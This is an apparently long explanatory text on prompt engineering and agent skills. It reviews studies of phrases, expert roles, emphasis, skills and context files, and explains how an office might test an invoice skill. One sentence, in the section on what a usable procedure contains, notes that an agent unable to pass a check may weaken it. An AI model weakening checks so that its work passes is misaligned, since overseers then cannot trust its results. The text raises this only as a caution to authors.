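A phrase can strongly affect a model's answers to individual questions without improving its answers on average. In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on the hard science questions of GPQA Diamond. They ran every question 100 times with each wording, at temperature zero. One prompt began with "Please answer the following question" and another with "I order you to answer the following question".

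On some questions, GPT-4o was up to 60 percentage points more accurate with "Please" than with "I order". On others, "I order" had a similar advantage, and the differences cancelled out over the whole test. Chance can't explain gaps that large, because with 100 independent runs per wording, it would rarely produce a gap of more than about 14 points on a single question.

An author who tries "Please" on one of the questions it helps will see a large, repeatable improvement. That result is a poor guide to other questions, because an author can't tell from a question's wording whether "Please" will help or hurt.

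Authors also tend to try a new phrase on tasks that have just failed. Suppose the model gets each of ten difficult invoices right half the time, whatever the prompt. On the first attempt it gets about five wrong. The author adds the $200 tip and reruns those five, and two or three now come out right. The tip seems to have fixed half the errors, although it had no effect. The author didn't rerun the five invoices that were right the first time, and two or three of those would probably have gone wrong on a second attempt.

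Removing the line that told the model how to format its answer did lower average accuracy in the Wharton tests. That line is an instruction by the definition above, because without it the model has no information about the required format. But Meincke and colleagues also found that instructions constraining the answer can lower performance.

### What an expert role changes

There is more reason to assign a role than to offer a tip, because a job title can affect the kind of answer a model gives. Roles are much less useful for getting facts right. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested expert roles on six open models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, accuracy was 71.6% without a role, 68.0% with the shortest version of an expert role and 66.3% with the longest. In one example, without a role, a model gave the correct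 chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice, but it miscounted the outcomes when given the role of a maths expert.

The same roles improved some open-ended answers, particularly when the task was to extract information or match a style. A "safety monitor" role also raised models' refusal rate for harmful requests on one test from 53.2% to 70.9%. That role names a duty, so it is closer to an instruction than "world-class expert" is.

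Hu and colleagues tested roles from the wrong field as a control. On two models trained for reasoning, almost any role improved the scores for reasoning, coding and science, and expert roles that matched the field did little or no better than the others. The gain on those models therefore came from the extra text rather than the expertise.

An average can hide what a role does to an answer. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 questions, and a model judge scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities:

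| Prompt | Depth | Clarity | Accuracy | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.05 | 4.39 |
| Generic expert | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.05 | 4.37 |
| Detailed role chosen for each question | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.01 | 4.38 |

The answers became deeper and harder to read, but no more accurate. Compared with no role, the detailed roles scored slightly higher on requests for advice (4.40 against 4.38) but lower on requests for an explanation (4.32 against 4.44). A prompt that asks how interest rates affect inflation is therefore probably better without telling the model to act as an economist.

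Newer models show a more serious cost. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, took real requests that assigned a role and removed only the role, leaving the task and its rules the same. The rules set things like the number of words or a fixed closing phrase, and a program checked them. These are the changes, in percentage points, when the role was present:

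| Model | Expert depth | Complete, usable result | Obeyed the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | +16.1 | −28.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +3.9 | −29.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +10.2 | −20.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.0 | +3.8 | −30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.7 | −17.0 |

Qwen3.5-397B was also the main judge of depth and usability, so its own large gains are somewhat suspect. Judges from three other companies confirmed the overall direction, and the gains in depth remained after the researchers controlled for answer length. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing, so the paper's claim of improvement "across eight models" is true only on average.

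The loss in the last column occurred in every model, and measuring it doesn't depend on a judge. Compliance fell most for rules about the text's content and changed less for rules about its outer format. Perhaps the role makes the model more likely to write what such an expert would usually write, which may not fit into exactly eight sentences. For the accounts office, a model told to be a "world-class accountant" could write a more learned report but break more of the 12 rules.

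A role may also help by filling a gap in the instruction. In one of Ji, Lee and colleagues' examples, a user wanted Python code to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in patients with brain and spinal injuries. The model described a generic method when given no role, but when "as a data scientist" was added, it covered how to handle the small number of sepsis cases and when the standard fluid treatment could be dangerous. A user who knows these points matter can ask for them directly, which is more reliable than hoping a job title implies them.

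Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends giving a model a role to focus its behaviour and tone. Its example is "You are a helpful coding assistant specializing in Python", which at least specifies the programming language.

### Capital letters and other emphasis

Emphasis can change how often a model follows an instruction. In the Ambig-SWE experiment, stronger wording about asking questions helped Claude Sonnet 4 but backfired on DeepSeek-V2. Sonnet 4 may have improved partly because the stronger wording also made clear that the user wanted questions.

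Emphasis can make newer models follow an instruction too readily. Anthropic warned developers that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to system prompts than earlier models did, so prompts written to stop a model from neglecting a tool could now make it use the tool when it shouldn't. It advised replacing "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." with "Use this tool when...". An author who moves an old prompt to a new model should therefore try it without the capitals.

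Capitals also don't resolve a contradiction. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* describes single requests to its coding agent that contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". The model could usually work out what the user wanted, but only with more careful reasoning. Anthropic concluded that it had been giving the agent too many constraints.

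A short note on which rule takes priority is more useful than capitals, because "ALWAYS keep the 200-word limit!!!" doesn't specify what to give up to meet the limit.

### Testing a phrase

For any phrase that is supposed to improve an answer, an author can start by asking what it tells the model that the model didn't know. If the phrase hints at something useful, the author can usually state it directly:

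| Phrase | What it might convey | A direct version |
|---|---|---|
| "I'll tip you $200" | a wish for a longer answer | "Explain each difference in two or three sentences." |
| "You are a world-class accountant" | the reader and level of detail | "Write for our auditor, who knows the accounting rules." |
| "Think step by step" | a wish to see the working | "Show how you calculated each total." |
| "I'll lose my job if this is wrong" | which errors matter most | "If you can't match an item, report it. Don't guess." |

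The next step is to run the same tasks repeatedly with and without the phrase, including tasks that already worked. For a role, the author should check both the quality of the answer and whether the model still follows the other rules, since the role may improve one and worsen the other.

An author should decide whether to keep a phrase by comparing results with and without it, even when the phrase seems to add no information. In 2022, adding "Let's think step by step" raised a model's score on MultiArith by 61 points, although the phrase contains nothing about the maths problem. An author who finds a phrase like that should keep it and test it again when the model changes.

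## Do skills and context files help at all?

The accounts office has put its remaining rules into the invoice skill, and the agent's checks now look good. The office can test whether the skill is the reason by comparing runs with and without it, as it would for a tip or an expert role. Several research groups made such comparisons in 2026. One found an average gain of 17 percentage points, and another found almost none.

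### A large gain on selected tasks

The larger figure comes from Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*. They collected 87 tasks from eight fields, such as estimating flood risk from river data. Each task comes with at least one skill that a person wrote, and a program checks the result. The agent works either with the skills in its folder or without them. The task never mentions the skills, so the agent has to pick them out by their descriptions. Eighteen combinations of model and harness attempted every task three times under each condition, which made 9,396 runs:

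| Model and harness | Without skills | With skills | Gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8% | 66.5% | +19.7 | 37.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% | +18.2 | 31.9% |
| GLM 5.1, OpenHands | 32.7% | 58.4% | +25.7 | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, OpenHands | 45.7% | 54.1% | +8.4 | 15.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, OpenHands | 16.0% | 20.1% | +4.1 | 4.9% |
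| Average of all 18 | 33.9% | 50.5% | +16.6 | 25.5% |

The last column allows for the fact that a model with a high baseline has less room to improve:

g = (p_with − p_without) / (1 − p_without)

Here p_with and p_without are the pass rates with and without skills. On balance, the skills turned about a quarter of the failures into successes. The first version of the benchmark, from February 2026, had a similar average gain of 16.2 points across 7,308 runs and seven combinations of model and harness.

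The flood task shows where such a gain can come from. Without the skill, agents tried simple thresholds or the wrong statistical distribution and succeeded in 1 of 54 runs. The skill contained the method that the US Geological Survey uses and the function calls for it, and agents given the skill succeeded in 37 of 54 runs.

Pass rates fell on 13 of the 87 tasks. The largest drop was 7.4 points, or four fewer successes in 54 runs, which could easily be chance. In the first version, pass rates fell on 16 of 84 tasks, one of them by 39.3 points. When Li and colleagues read runs from tasks where pass rates fell, they found that skills had sometimes led agents to use a more elaborate method than the task needed.

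### Why the average is probably too high

The average comes from testing good skills on tasks where skills matter. Li and colleagues accepted 87 of 400 proposed tasks, and they rejected those on which skills made no measurable difference. If skills added 16 points on half of all tasks and nothing on the rest, discarding the rest would raise the average from 8 points to 16. The skills were also much better than usual, averaging 10.1 on a 12-point quality scale, compared with 6.2 for public skills. Li and colleagues call this an optimistic scenario.

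*SkillsBench Review*, an outside critique of the first version, found that the skills also fitted their tasks unusually closely. Every skill file that the reviewers examined came from the person who wrote its task. One task asked how hedge funds' holdings had changed between the second and third quarters of 2025, and its skill included a script for comparing those two quarters. The script didn't contain the answer, but an office that downloads a public skill will rarely get one that fits its task so closely. The hedge-fund task still has one of the ten largest gains in the current version, from 0% to 68.5%.

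The figures for individual fields are less reliable than the average. In the first version, gains ranged from 4.5 points in software to 51.9 in healthcare, but the healthcare figure was based on two tasks. The current version groups its tasks differently, and gains now range from 9.7 points in mathematics to 28.8 in natural science, with 11.6 in software. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on agent skills, cautions that such differences may come from how people built the tasks, how strict the checks were and how good the skills were.

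The benchmark also leaves out work that a program can't check, such as judging whether a non-compete clause is enforceable. The reviewers suggest that skills might help most with such work, which is possible, but we can't tell from these results.

Li and colleagues did not test irrelevant text of the same length, so they can't rule out that some of the gain comes from having more text in the prompt. The extra length seems unlikely to explain the largest gains, since irrelevant text wouldn't tell an agent which flood formula to use.

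### When the agent has to find the skill

In SkillsBench, an agent's folder contains only the skills for its task, but a company may have hundreds installed, and public collections hold far more. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that skills helped substantially less when agents had to search a large collection and use general skills. Adapting the retrieved skills to the task recovered much of the lost benefit, but only if the collection contained relevant skills.

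Two other studies also found that skills helped less when agents didn't get the right ones. In *SkillNet* (2026), agents did worse when they had to search a library of more than 2,000 skills than when they were given the right ones, especially on hard tasks, because they often missed relevant skills or found only some of them. In *SkillFlow* (2025), retrieved skills helped on SkillsBench, where the library had matching skills, but not on a second benchmark that the library didn't cover.

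A large collection may also hold several skills for the same task, like those compared in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026), so an agent can find a relevant skill but miss the best one. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) is designed to separate these effects by comparing agents that have no skill, the right skill or a free choice from an installed library, on research tasks in biology and materials science. Its first version describes the design but has no results.

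### Almost no gain in ordinary programming

In *SWE-Skills-Bench*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started from the skills instead of the tasks. They took 98 public programming skills and had a model write ten tasks to exercise each one in a real code repository. Four combinations of model and harness attempted each task once with the skill and once without, giving 3,920 pairs of runs. The harness loaded the skill at the start, so the agent couldn't overlook it.

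On average, the code passed 76.6% of a task's checks without the skill and 76.9% with it. The two scores were identical in 69% of the pairs. In another 6%, they differed by at least 50 points, but gains and losses were about equally common. Many of those large differences are probably due to chance, since each condition had only one run per task.

Han and colleagues also tested each skill separately. Four skills helped significantly, two did harm, and 92 had no significant effect. At the 5% threshold they used, 98 skills with no effect would produce up to about five significant results by chance. So some of the six are probably false positives, especially those with effects of only 3 to 5 points. The two large effects are more convincing. A skill for a configuration library called Viper raised scores by 17.7 points and helped in all four combinations, while a skill for asynchronous Python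 code lowered scores by 17.0 points and did harm in all four.

Some of the 92 other skills may still be useful, because ten tasks are too few to detect a modest effect. One skill gained 10.1 points without reaching significance. But the average over all 98 skills is close to zero, and it is much more precise than the result for any one skill.

SkillsBench found a gain of 11.6 points in software, which differs from Han and colleagues' result. Selection probably explains much of the gap, since Han and colleagues kept skills that made no difference. Their tasks also came with detailed acceptance criteria, which may already have included much of what the agent needed. And models are trained on a great deal of public code, so a general guide to a popular tool may add little.

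Han and colleagues' individual cases support this last explanation. All 40 runs with the Viper skill used the Viper library, as required. Without the skill, only 20 of 40 did, and the others often used home-made code that failed the checks. A skill for the testing tool Vitest helped only one combination, Codex with GPT-5.4-mini. Without the skill, that combination installed the tools it needed in 4 of 10 tasks and submitted untested code in the other 6. With the skill, it installed them every time, and its score rose by 41 points. The other three combinations already installed the tools in 9 or 10 tasks without the skill, so the skill made little difference.

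A skill can also do harm by supplying a detail that the task overrides. One task asked for four files in a folder called `ci/`. The skill contained a template for that kind of file, but with a different folder in its first line. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed all 16 checks without the skill. With the skill, it put the files in the template's folder and failed 14 of the checks.

### Agents obey context files but solve no more tasks

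Unlike a skill, a context file loads for every task. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of these files in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*. They built 138 new tasks from 12 Python repositories whose developers had written a context file, and added 300 older tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from popular projects. Four agents attempted the tasks without a context file and with a model-generated one. They also attempted the new tasks with the developers' own file.

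The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points on average, but a difference at least this large would turn up about one time in five if the files had no effect (p = 0.21). Generated files lowered success by 0.5 points on the older tasks and 2 points on the new ones, and neither change was significant. The developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones (p = 0.038).

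Generated files raised the cost per task by 20% on the older tasks and 23% on the new ones, and the developers' files raised it by about 19%. If a file adds 20% to the cost, the success rate must also rise by a fifth, for example from 50% to 60%, to keep the cost per solved task the same. A smaller gain can still be worth paying for, because a failed task also takes up a programmer's time.

Agents followed the context files, so ignored instructions don't explain why the files failed. Agents used uv, a program that installs Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the context file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more files, but much of this extra work didn't lead to a correct solution.

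Many of the files described how the repository was organised, which is a common recommendation. Gloaguen and colleagues found that these overviews did not meaningfully reduce the number of steps an agent took before first opening a file that the real solution had changed. An agent can list folders and search code itself, so an overview mostly repeats what it would find anyway.

Whether a model follows an instruction is a separate question from whether the instruction helps, and the tests in this study measured only one kind of help, whether the code worked. If a team wants every function documented in a certain style, a line in the context file can achieve that without fixing any more bugs. An author should therefore measure the result that a line is meant to produce, which for a style rule is how often the code follows the style.

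A smaller study from July 2026 also found no measurable benefit. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran Claude Code on 15 tasks and Codex on 17, three times each. The agents had no context file, the whole file in the prompt, or a set of separate pages that they could look up:

| Guidance | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Whole file in the prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
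| Separate pages | 55.6% | 52.9% |

This is weak evidence on its own. Khatri calculates that a study of this size would miss even a 30-point effect 43% of the time, and that reliably detecting a 10-point effect would take 120 to 200 tasks.

In one failed task that Khatri examined, the code had to refresh a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. In another, the agent built a whole optimisation step and introduced a bug. None of the near misses Khatri examined came from a missing fact about the repository, so a better context file probably wouldn't have fixed them.

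One file, which warned that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes, did seem to save time. Claude Code ran the full set 3.7 times per attempt without the file and 2.4 times with it, and the average duration fell from 45 minutes to 34. Khatri noticed this only after the experiment, and it comes from just five tasks, so the result needs repeating. The benefit is plausible, though, because without a warning an agent can learn that the tests are slow only by running them.

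### What the guidance has to supply

These results suggest that guidance helps when it supplies something the model doesn't know and can't easily find. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing this directly. Five models handled 97 simulated requests from a bank's customers, with and without three skill files that covered conversation, banking procedures and how to search. In one condition, the prompt contained exactly the documents the request called for. In the other, the agent had to search 698 documents and often got irrelevant or incomplete results.

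Averaging the five models' results gives these success rates:

| Access to documents | Without skill files | With skill files |
|---|---|---|
| Right documents supplied | 34.6% | 31.9% |
| Agent has to search | 10.9% | 14.0% |

Skill files made no difference overall, but they did relatively better when agents had to search. Lim and colleagues looked at cases where a model solved a task either with the skill files or without them, but not both. When the right documents were in the prompt, the model succeeded only with the skill files in 36 cases and only without them in 49. When the agent had to search, the counts were 37 and 22. The share of cases favoring skill files was 42% with the documents in the prompt and 63% with search, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.016). That calculation treats the cases as independent, but the same 97 tasks recur for all five models, so the evidence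 is probably somewhat weaker than the p-value suggests.

The table also shows that skill files are a poor substitute for good search. Supplying the right documents tripled the success rate, while the skill files made up for only a small part of the drop caused by poor search.

Skill files had one benefit in both conditions. Every model got more of the details right when it changed the bank's records. This hardly affected the number of solved tasks, because a typical task required eight such changes and a single error was enough to fail the task.

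The accounts office can apply the same idea to each line of its skill:

| Line in the skill | Could the agent manage without it? | Likely benefit |
|---|---|---|
| "An invoice lists items, quantities and prices." | Yes, the model knows this | None |
| "Purchase orders are in the folder orders/." | Yes, by listing the folders | Saves a step at most |
| "Searching the full archive takes 20 minutes. Try this year's folder first." | Only by losing 20 minutes | Saves time |
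| "Accept a freight charge of up to 2%." | No, it is the office's own policy | Prevents wrong verdicts |

The table gives only a first guess. Half of the runs without the Viper skill used the library, so a model may know something and still not act on it. A line that repeats common knowledge can therefore help if the agent tends not to act on that knowledge.

Whether skills and context files help may also depend on the model. None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026, which probably need less general advice. Somebody still has to give them specific information, such as an office's freight policy.

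### Skills that models write for themselves

If a skill helps by supplying what the model lacks, a skill that the model writes for itself should help much less. SkillsBench tested this by having one agent read the task and write a skill for it, using Anthropic's skill-creator, a skill for writing skills. A fresh agent then attempted the task with the new skill. Compared with having no skill, success fell by 8.1 points in Claude Code, 11.3 in Codex and 11.5 in Gemini CLI. Human-written skills raised it by 18 to 25 points in the same three harnesses. In the benchmark's first version, self-written skills lowered success by only 1.3 points.

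Bad content explains only part of the fall. Li and colleagues read a small sample of runs, and in 10 of the 12 from Codex and Gemini CLI, the second agent never opened the new skills, so something else in the set-up must have lowered those scores. In one Claude Code run, writing the skill crowded out the task itself.

When agents did use the skills, confidently stated errors in them caused problems. One task asked for the mass of an object from a 3D scan. The model had written in its skill that the scan's coordinates were in millimetres, and the answer was wrong by a factor of about 1,000. The human-written skill contained a warning against this assumption. Li and colleagues later changed the checker to also accept the millimetre reading, so the original task may have been ambiguous.

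Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillLearnBench*, seem to contradict this, because in their test every method of writing skills with a model beat having none. They used 20 tasks in 100 variants. Six models wrote the skills, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always did the tasks:

| Skill | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 10.2% |
| Model writes it in one pass | 30.4% |
| Model revises it after its own attempt | 31.1% |
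| Model revises it after hints from a teacher | 27.5% |
| Model uses a version of skill-creator | 27.3% |
| People write it | 74.5% |

Feedback can't explain the conflict, since skills that a model wrote in one pass did about as well as the revised ones. The choice of tasks is a better explanation. Most of the 20 tasks came from SkillsBench, but Zhong and colleagues modified them and kept only those that an agent usually failed without a skill. A bad skill can spoil a run only if the agent would otherwise have succeeded, so these tasks left little to spoil. The effect of a skill on the success rate is:

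change = (1 − b) × h − b × d

Here b is the success rate without the skill, h is the share of failures that the skill repairs, and d is the share of successes that it spoils. Suppose a skill repairs a quarter of the failures and spoils half of the successes. If b is 10%, success rises by 17.5 points. If b is 45%, it falls by 8.75 points. These values for h and d are invented, but they show that skills of the same quality can look helpful in one benchmark and harmful in the other.

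Feedback made more difference over several rounds. Zhong and colleagues extended two of the methods to four rounds on three office tasks, such as filling in court forms. Success rose briefly and then fell sharply when the model revised the skill using only its own attempts, but it kept rising through the fourth round when the model could question a teacher. The teacher was another model with access to the human-written skills, so its hints contained knowledge that the first model lacked. The test covered only three tasks and one skill-writing model, but the result fits the other evidence that revision helps if it brings in new information.

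An accounts office that wants a model to draft its invoice skill should therefore give it material such as last year's corrected invoices, the freight policy and the mistakes the auditor found, not just the request "write a skill for checking invoices". Someone who knows the work should then check every factual claim in the draft, because the next agent may rely on it without question, as happened with the millimetres.

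## What makes one skill work better than another?

An accounts office searching a public marketplace for an invoice skill will find many with similar names and descriptions. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) measured how much the choice matters. The researchers took 23 SkillsBench tasks that each come with a single skill and searched 37,596 public skills for alternatives. A model ranked the search results by relevance, and the researchers kept the top five. Three combinations of model and harness then attempted each task three times with each alternative, with the original skill and with no skill.

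Each pairing of a task and a combination forms a group, for a total of 69. The rival skills' pass rates differed in 27 groups (39%). In 16 groups (23%), the skill ranked most relevant did worse than at least one ranked below it.

Three runs per skill are too few to tell how much of this is chance. If all five rivals were equally good and every run had a 50% chance of success, their pass rates would still differ in more than 98% of groups. In five groups, one rival passed all three runs and another failed all three, but under the same assumptions, chance would produce about that many such groups out of 27. The skills' contents are better evidence because they can explain why one skill should do better than another.

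### Relevant to the topic but not to the work

One task was to put medical laboratory results into consistent units. The agent had to delete incomplete records, tidy the number formats, find the values in the wrong unit, and convert them. It could infer a value's unit from what is physically possible. For example, a blood glucose of 5.5 is normal in millimoles per litre but would be fatal in milligrams per decilitre.

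The top-ranked skill, a medical unit converter, works only if the agent already knows both units, so the agent must do the hardest step itself. The second-ranked skill, a clinical data cleaner, also covers incomplete rows and values outside clinical limits.

Cheng and colleagues turned this kind of comparison into a score. A model splits the task into operations and judges whether a skill supports each one fully, partly, not at all, or in a way that conflicts with the task's rules. Partial support means that the agent must add some logic of its own. The score is:

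score = (F + 0.5P − C) / N

Here F, P and C are the numbers of operations with full, partial and conflicting support, and N is the number of operations in the task. These illustrative labels show how it works:

| Operation | Unit converter | Data cleaner |
|---|---|---|
| Delete incomplete records | none | full |
| Tidy number formats | none | none |
| Find values in the wrong unit | none | partial |
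| Convert them | full | partial |
| Score | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Choosing the rival with the highest score, instead of the one ranked most relevant, raised the pass rate in all three combinations:

| Model and harness | No skill | Most relevant rival | Highest-scoring rival | Original skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 36.2% | 42.0% | 46.4% | 49.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, OpenClaw | 29.0% | 40.6% | 44.9% | 44.9% |
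| Qwen3.5-27B, OpenCode | 17.4% | 14.5% | 20.3% | 18.8% |

The gains of 4.35 to 5.80 percentage points are only three or four extra successes in 69 runs. Cheng and colleagues also devised the score after looking at results on these same tasks, so it still needs a test on new ones. The evidence is suggestive at best, but an office can easily check a skill before downloading it by listing the steps of the job and marking those the skill leaves to the agent.

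### What a usable procedure contains

Cheng and colleagues then looked for other differences between good and bad skills. They started with ten groups in which one skill passed every run and another failed every run. A model proposed patterns based on the skills, run logs and outputs, and two researchers checked those patterns. This produced 17 authoring practices. Nobody has tested them one at a time, and some are based on a single case.

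Several practices turn what a skill promises into steps an agent can carry out. "Use the reference ranges" is too vague. A more useful instruction is "Before converting a value, look up its normal range in references/ranges.csv", which specifies which file to open, when and why. For a script, the skill should give the exact command, the inputs and the expected output, and the script has to be in the folder. An example should mark which parts to replace. The template that led Claude Haiku 4.5 to put files in the wrong folder didn't mark the folder name as something to replace.

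Other practices specify the result but leave the method open. The medical skill might allow any conversion method as long as every value ends up in the stated unit and no complete record disappears. Requiring one method can do harm. On an exam-scheduling task, one agent succeeded in all three runs without skills but ran out of time in all three runs with skills that favoured a demanding optimisation method. The requirements should stay the same during repairs, because an agent that can't pass a check may otherwise weaken it.

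A good skill also covers what to do when a step fails: how to find the cause, what to change before retrying, and when to stop or switch methods. Finally, it includes a check of the finished deliverable. An agent may verify its figures and then save them in the wrong column, so it should open the saved file and check that too. If it changes anything afterwards, it should repeat the checks that the change affects.

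A larger study provides some support for concrete procedures. Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale*, generated about 1,000 tasks from 500 public skills and had a model judge score how well agents followed each skill's instructions. Having the skill raised that score by 38.1 points in media and file processing, where skills tend to spell out exact steps, but by only 16.7 points in testing and code quality, where they tend to state general principles. Data processing started even lower than media processing but gained only 19.0 points, so a low starting point doesn't explain the pattern.

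An agent can raise this score by following the skill without doing the job any better. Most of the models completed the tasks well even without the skills. Still, an author can use the method to see which lines have an effect. Without a skill for the Hugging Face command-line tool, one agent used the outdated command `huggingface-cli` throughout. With the skill, it used the current `hf`.

When an agent breaks a rule, the skill's author has to decide whether the wording caused the mistake. In an example from *SkillAxe* (2026), an agent used a pale yellow (FFF2CC) where the author wanted FFFF00. If the rule said only "yellow", the author should add the colour code. If the rule already included the code, the agent made the mistake, and rewriting the rule is unlikely to help.

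### Using several skills together

Many jobs need more than one skill. Cheng and colleagues took 41 tasks that come with at least three and kept the skills the same, but varied the instructions for combining them. One version only told the agent to use the skills. The others added an order of use, a plan with a goal for each stage, or a list of dependencies that named the file each step needs and the file it produces:

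| Model and harness | No skills | Skills only | Order | Stages | Dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 44.7% | 52.0% | 52.8% | 55.3% | 58.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, OpenClaw | 35.0% | 39.8% | 48.0% | 51.2% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, OpenCode | 11.4% | 21.1% | 22.0% | 25.2% | 27.6% |

Across all three combinations, 169 of 369 runs succeeded with dependencies, compared with 139 for the skills alone. The researchers wrote the plans by hand for each task, so part of this gain may come from their having thought the task through. A reusable skill can't include a plan for every future task.

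The advantage of dependencies over stages is less certain. With GPT-5.5, dependencies led to four more successes, three of them on a single task, which was to extract dates and totals from photographed receipts into a spreadsheet. The agent failed all three runs with each of the other versions but passed all three with dependencies, where it had to save the text of the receipts in one file and the extracted fields in another. In one run, it noticed doubtful fields, went back to the saved text, corrected them and rebuilt the spreadsheet. Intermediate files are easy to ask for, and they also let a person see where an error began.

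### Does the layout of a skill matter?

An author can put everything in one SKILL.md or keep that file short and move the details into other files, as Anthropic recommends. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SkillJuror*, tested this choice separately from the content. A model rewrote the skills for 82 SkillsBench tasks in both layouts. Automatic checks, a model's review and human decisions on doubtful cases were meant to ensure that both kept the same instructions, limits and scripts. GPT-5.4 in Codex then attempted each task five times under each condition:

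| | No skill | One file | Split files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill resources opened per run | none | 1.18 | 3.85 |
| Successful runs out of 410 | 119 (29.0%) | 172 (42.0%) | 189 (46.1%) |
| Average cost per run | $0.60 | $0.54 | $0.61 |

When the skill was split into several files, the agent opened more of it and returned to it more often late in a run, while checking or repairing its work. It is unclear whether the agent also succeeded more often. Its success rate rose by 4.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.9 to +10.1. The split version did better on 23 tasks, worse on 15 and equally well on 44. Having the content at all made a much bigger difference, since even the one-file version raised success by 13 points.

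Results on single tasks suggest when each layout might help. On a task to reproduce a machine-learning method in code, splitting the files raised success from none of five runs to all five. The agent found the right reference file and could run a test to check its changes. On a task to index a video tutorial, splitting the files lowered success from five runs to two, as the agent was held up by repairing paths to helper scripts and by slow speech recognition.

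Chen and colleagues suggest splitting skills into separate files for work like code repair, but keeping exact limits and output formats together in one file. They drew this advice from the same runs, so it remains a hypothesis. The reasoning is sensible, though, because a limit in a separate file has no effect unless the agent opens that file.

### Getting the right skill to load

An agent chooses skills by their names and descriptions, so it can fail to load a skill the task needs (a missed trigger) or load one that doesn't fit the task (a false trigger).

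Whether an agent opens a skill can depend on the model as well as the skill's description. In *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026), agents looked for security flaws in programs that run on a blockchain. With the same harness and skills, GPT-5.5 opened skills in all 40 audits and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in none.

Vague descriptions can nevertheless make skills compete for the same request. In *SkillSeam*, Kang (2026) took a small collection of skills whose descriptions gave clear yes-or-no conditions and replaced these with bland labels. The number of tasks with such competition rose from 3 to 30 out of 32, and the agent loaded 3.7 times as much skill text. Accuracy fell by only 3.1 points, so a test of the final answers would barely have shown the problem. Kang had already introduced several other faults into the collection, so the effect may be smaller in a collection without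 them.

Zhang and colleagues found a more modest effect in their study of public skills. They ran a keyword search over 20,000 of the descriptions. The search ranked the right skill first for 88.5% of queries when that skill's description passed their checks and for 82.6% when it didn't. The gap may be larger or smaller when a model reads the descriptions instead. The researchers recommend the pattern "[Verb] [what]. Use when [trigger]", with the main use near the beginning.

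When skills overlap, the agent's choice between them can depend on how the user phrases a request. Kang gave an agent an expense skill and a near-duplicate. In 8 of 16 pairs of requests with the same meaning, such as "record one personal expense" and "log one personal purchase", the agent's first choice changed with the wording. It never changed when the second skill was unrelated. Merging or deleting duplicates is probably better than polishing both descriptions.

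It is less clear whether a description should also say what the skill is not for. Cheng and colleagues recommend this, but in one of Kang's comparisons, accuracy was 91.0% without such limits and 85.7% with them. An author who adds a "not for" line should therefore test the description with and without it.

A test of triggers needs requests that should load the skill and requests that shouldn't. For the invoice skill, it might include these:

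| Request | Should it load? | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| "Check this invoice against its order." | yes | the obvious case |
| "Did they charge us for more than we bought?" | yes | different words for the same job |
| "Write an invoice for Northfield Council." | no | the same keyword, but another job |
| "Which invoices are due on Friday?" | no | a related job |
| "Translate this letter." | no | an unrelated job |

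The author runs each request several times, with the office's other skills installed, and looks in the log to see whether the agent opened SKILL.md. Two rates summarise the result:

missed-trigger rate = runs that should load the skill but don't / all runs that should

false-trigger rate = runs that load the skill but shouldn't / all runs that shouldn't

A skill that loads for every request has a missed-trigger rate of zero, so tests must also measure how often it loads when it isn't needed. If the skill fails to load when it should, the author can repeat the request and name the skill in the prompt. If the agent then does the job well, the problem is in the description or the model's choice of skills, not the body. If it still fails, a better description won't be enough. An agent may also load a skill but not follow it correctly. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) found that agents misapplied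 or ignored the guidance in 10.0% of cases with a skill.

### Do recommended practices predict success?

Hong, Imani and Ahmed (2026), in *From Anatomy to Smells*, collected advice on writing skills from 29 online sources and kept 26 practices that most of the relevant sources supported. They call a violation a "skill smell", after the programmers' term "code smell" for a sign of poor quality. Among 238 skills from popular repositories, only one had no smells, and the average skill had 10.5. In 69% of the files, there was no step for checking the result. In 32%, the description left out what the skill does, when to use it or useful keywords. One skill for looking up software documentation had the vague name "dig".

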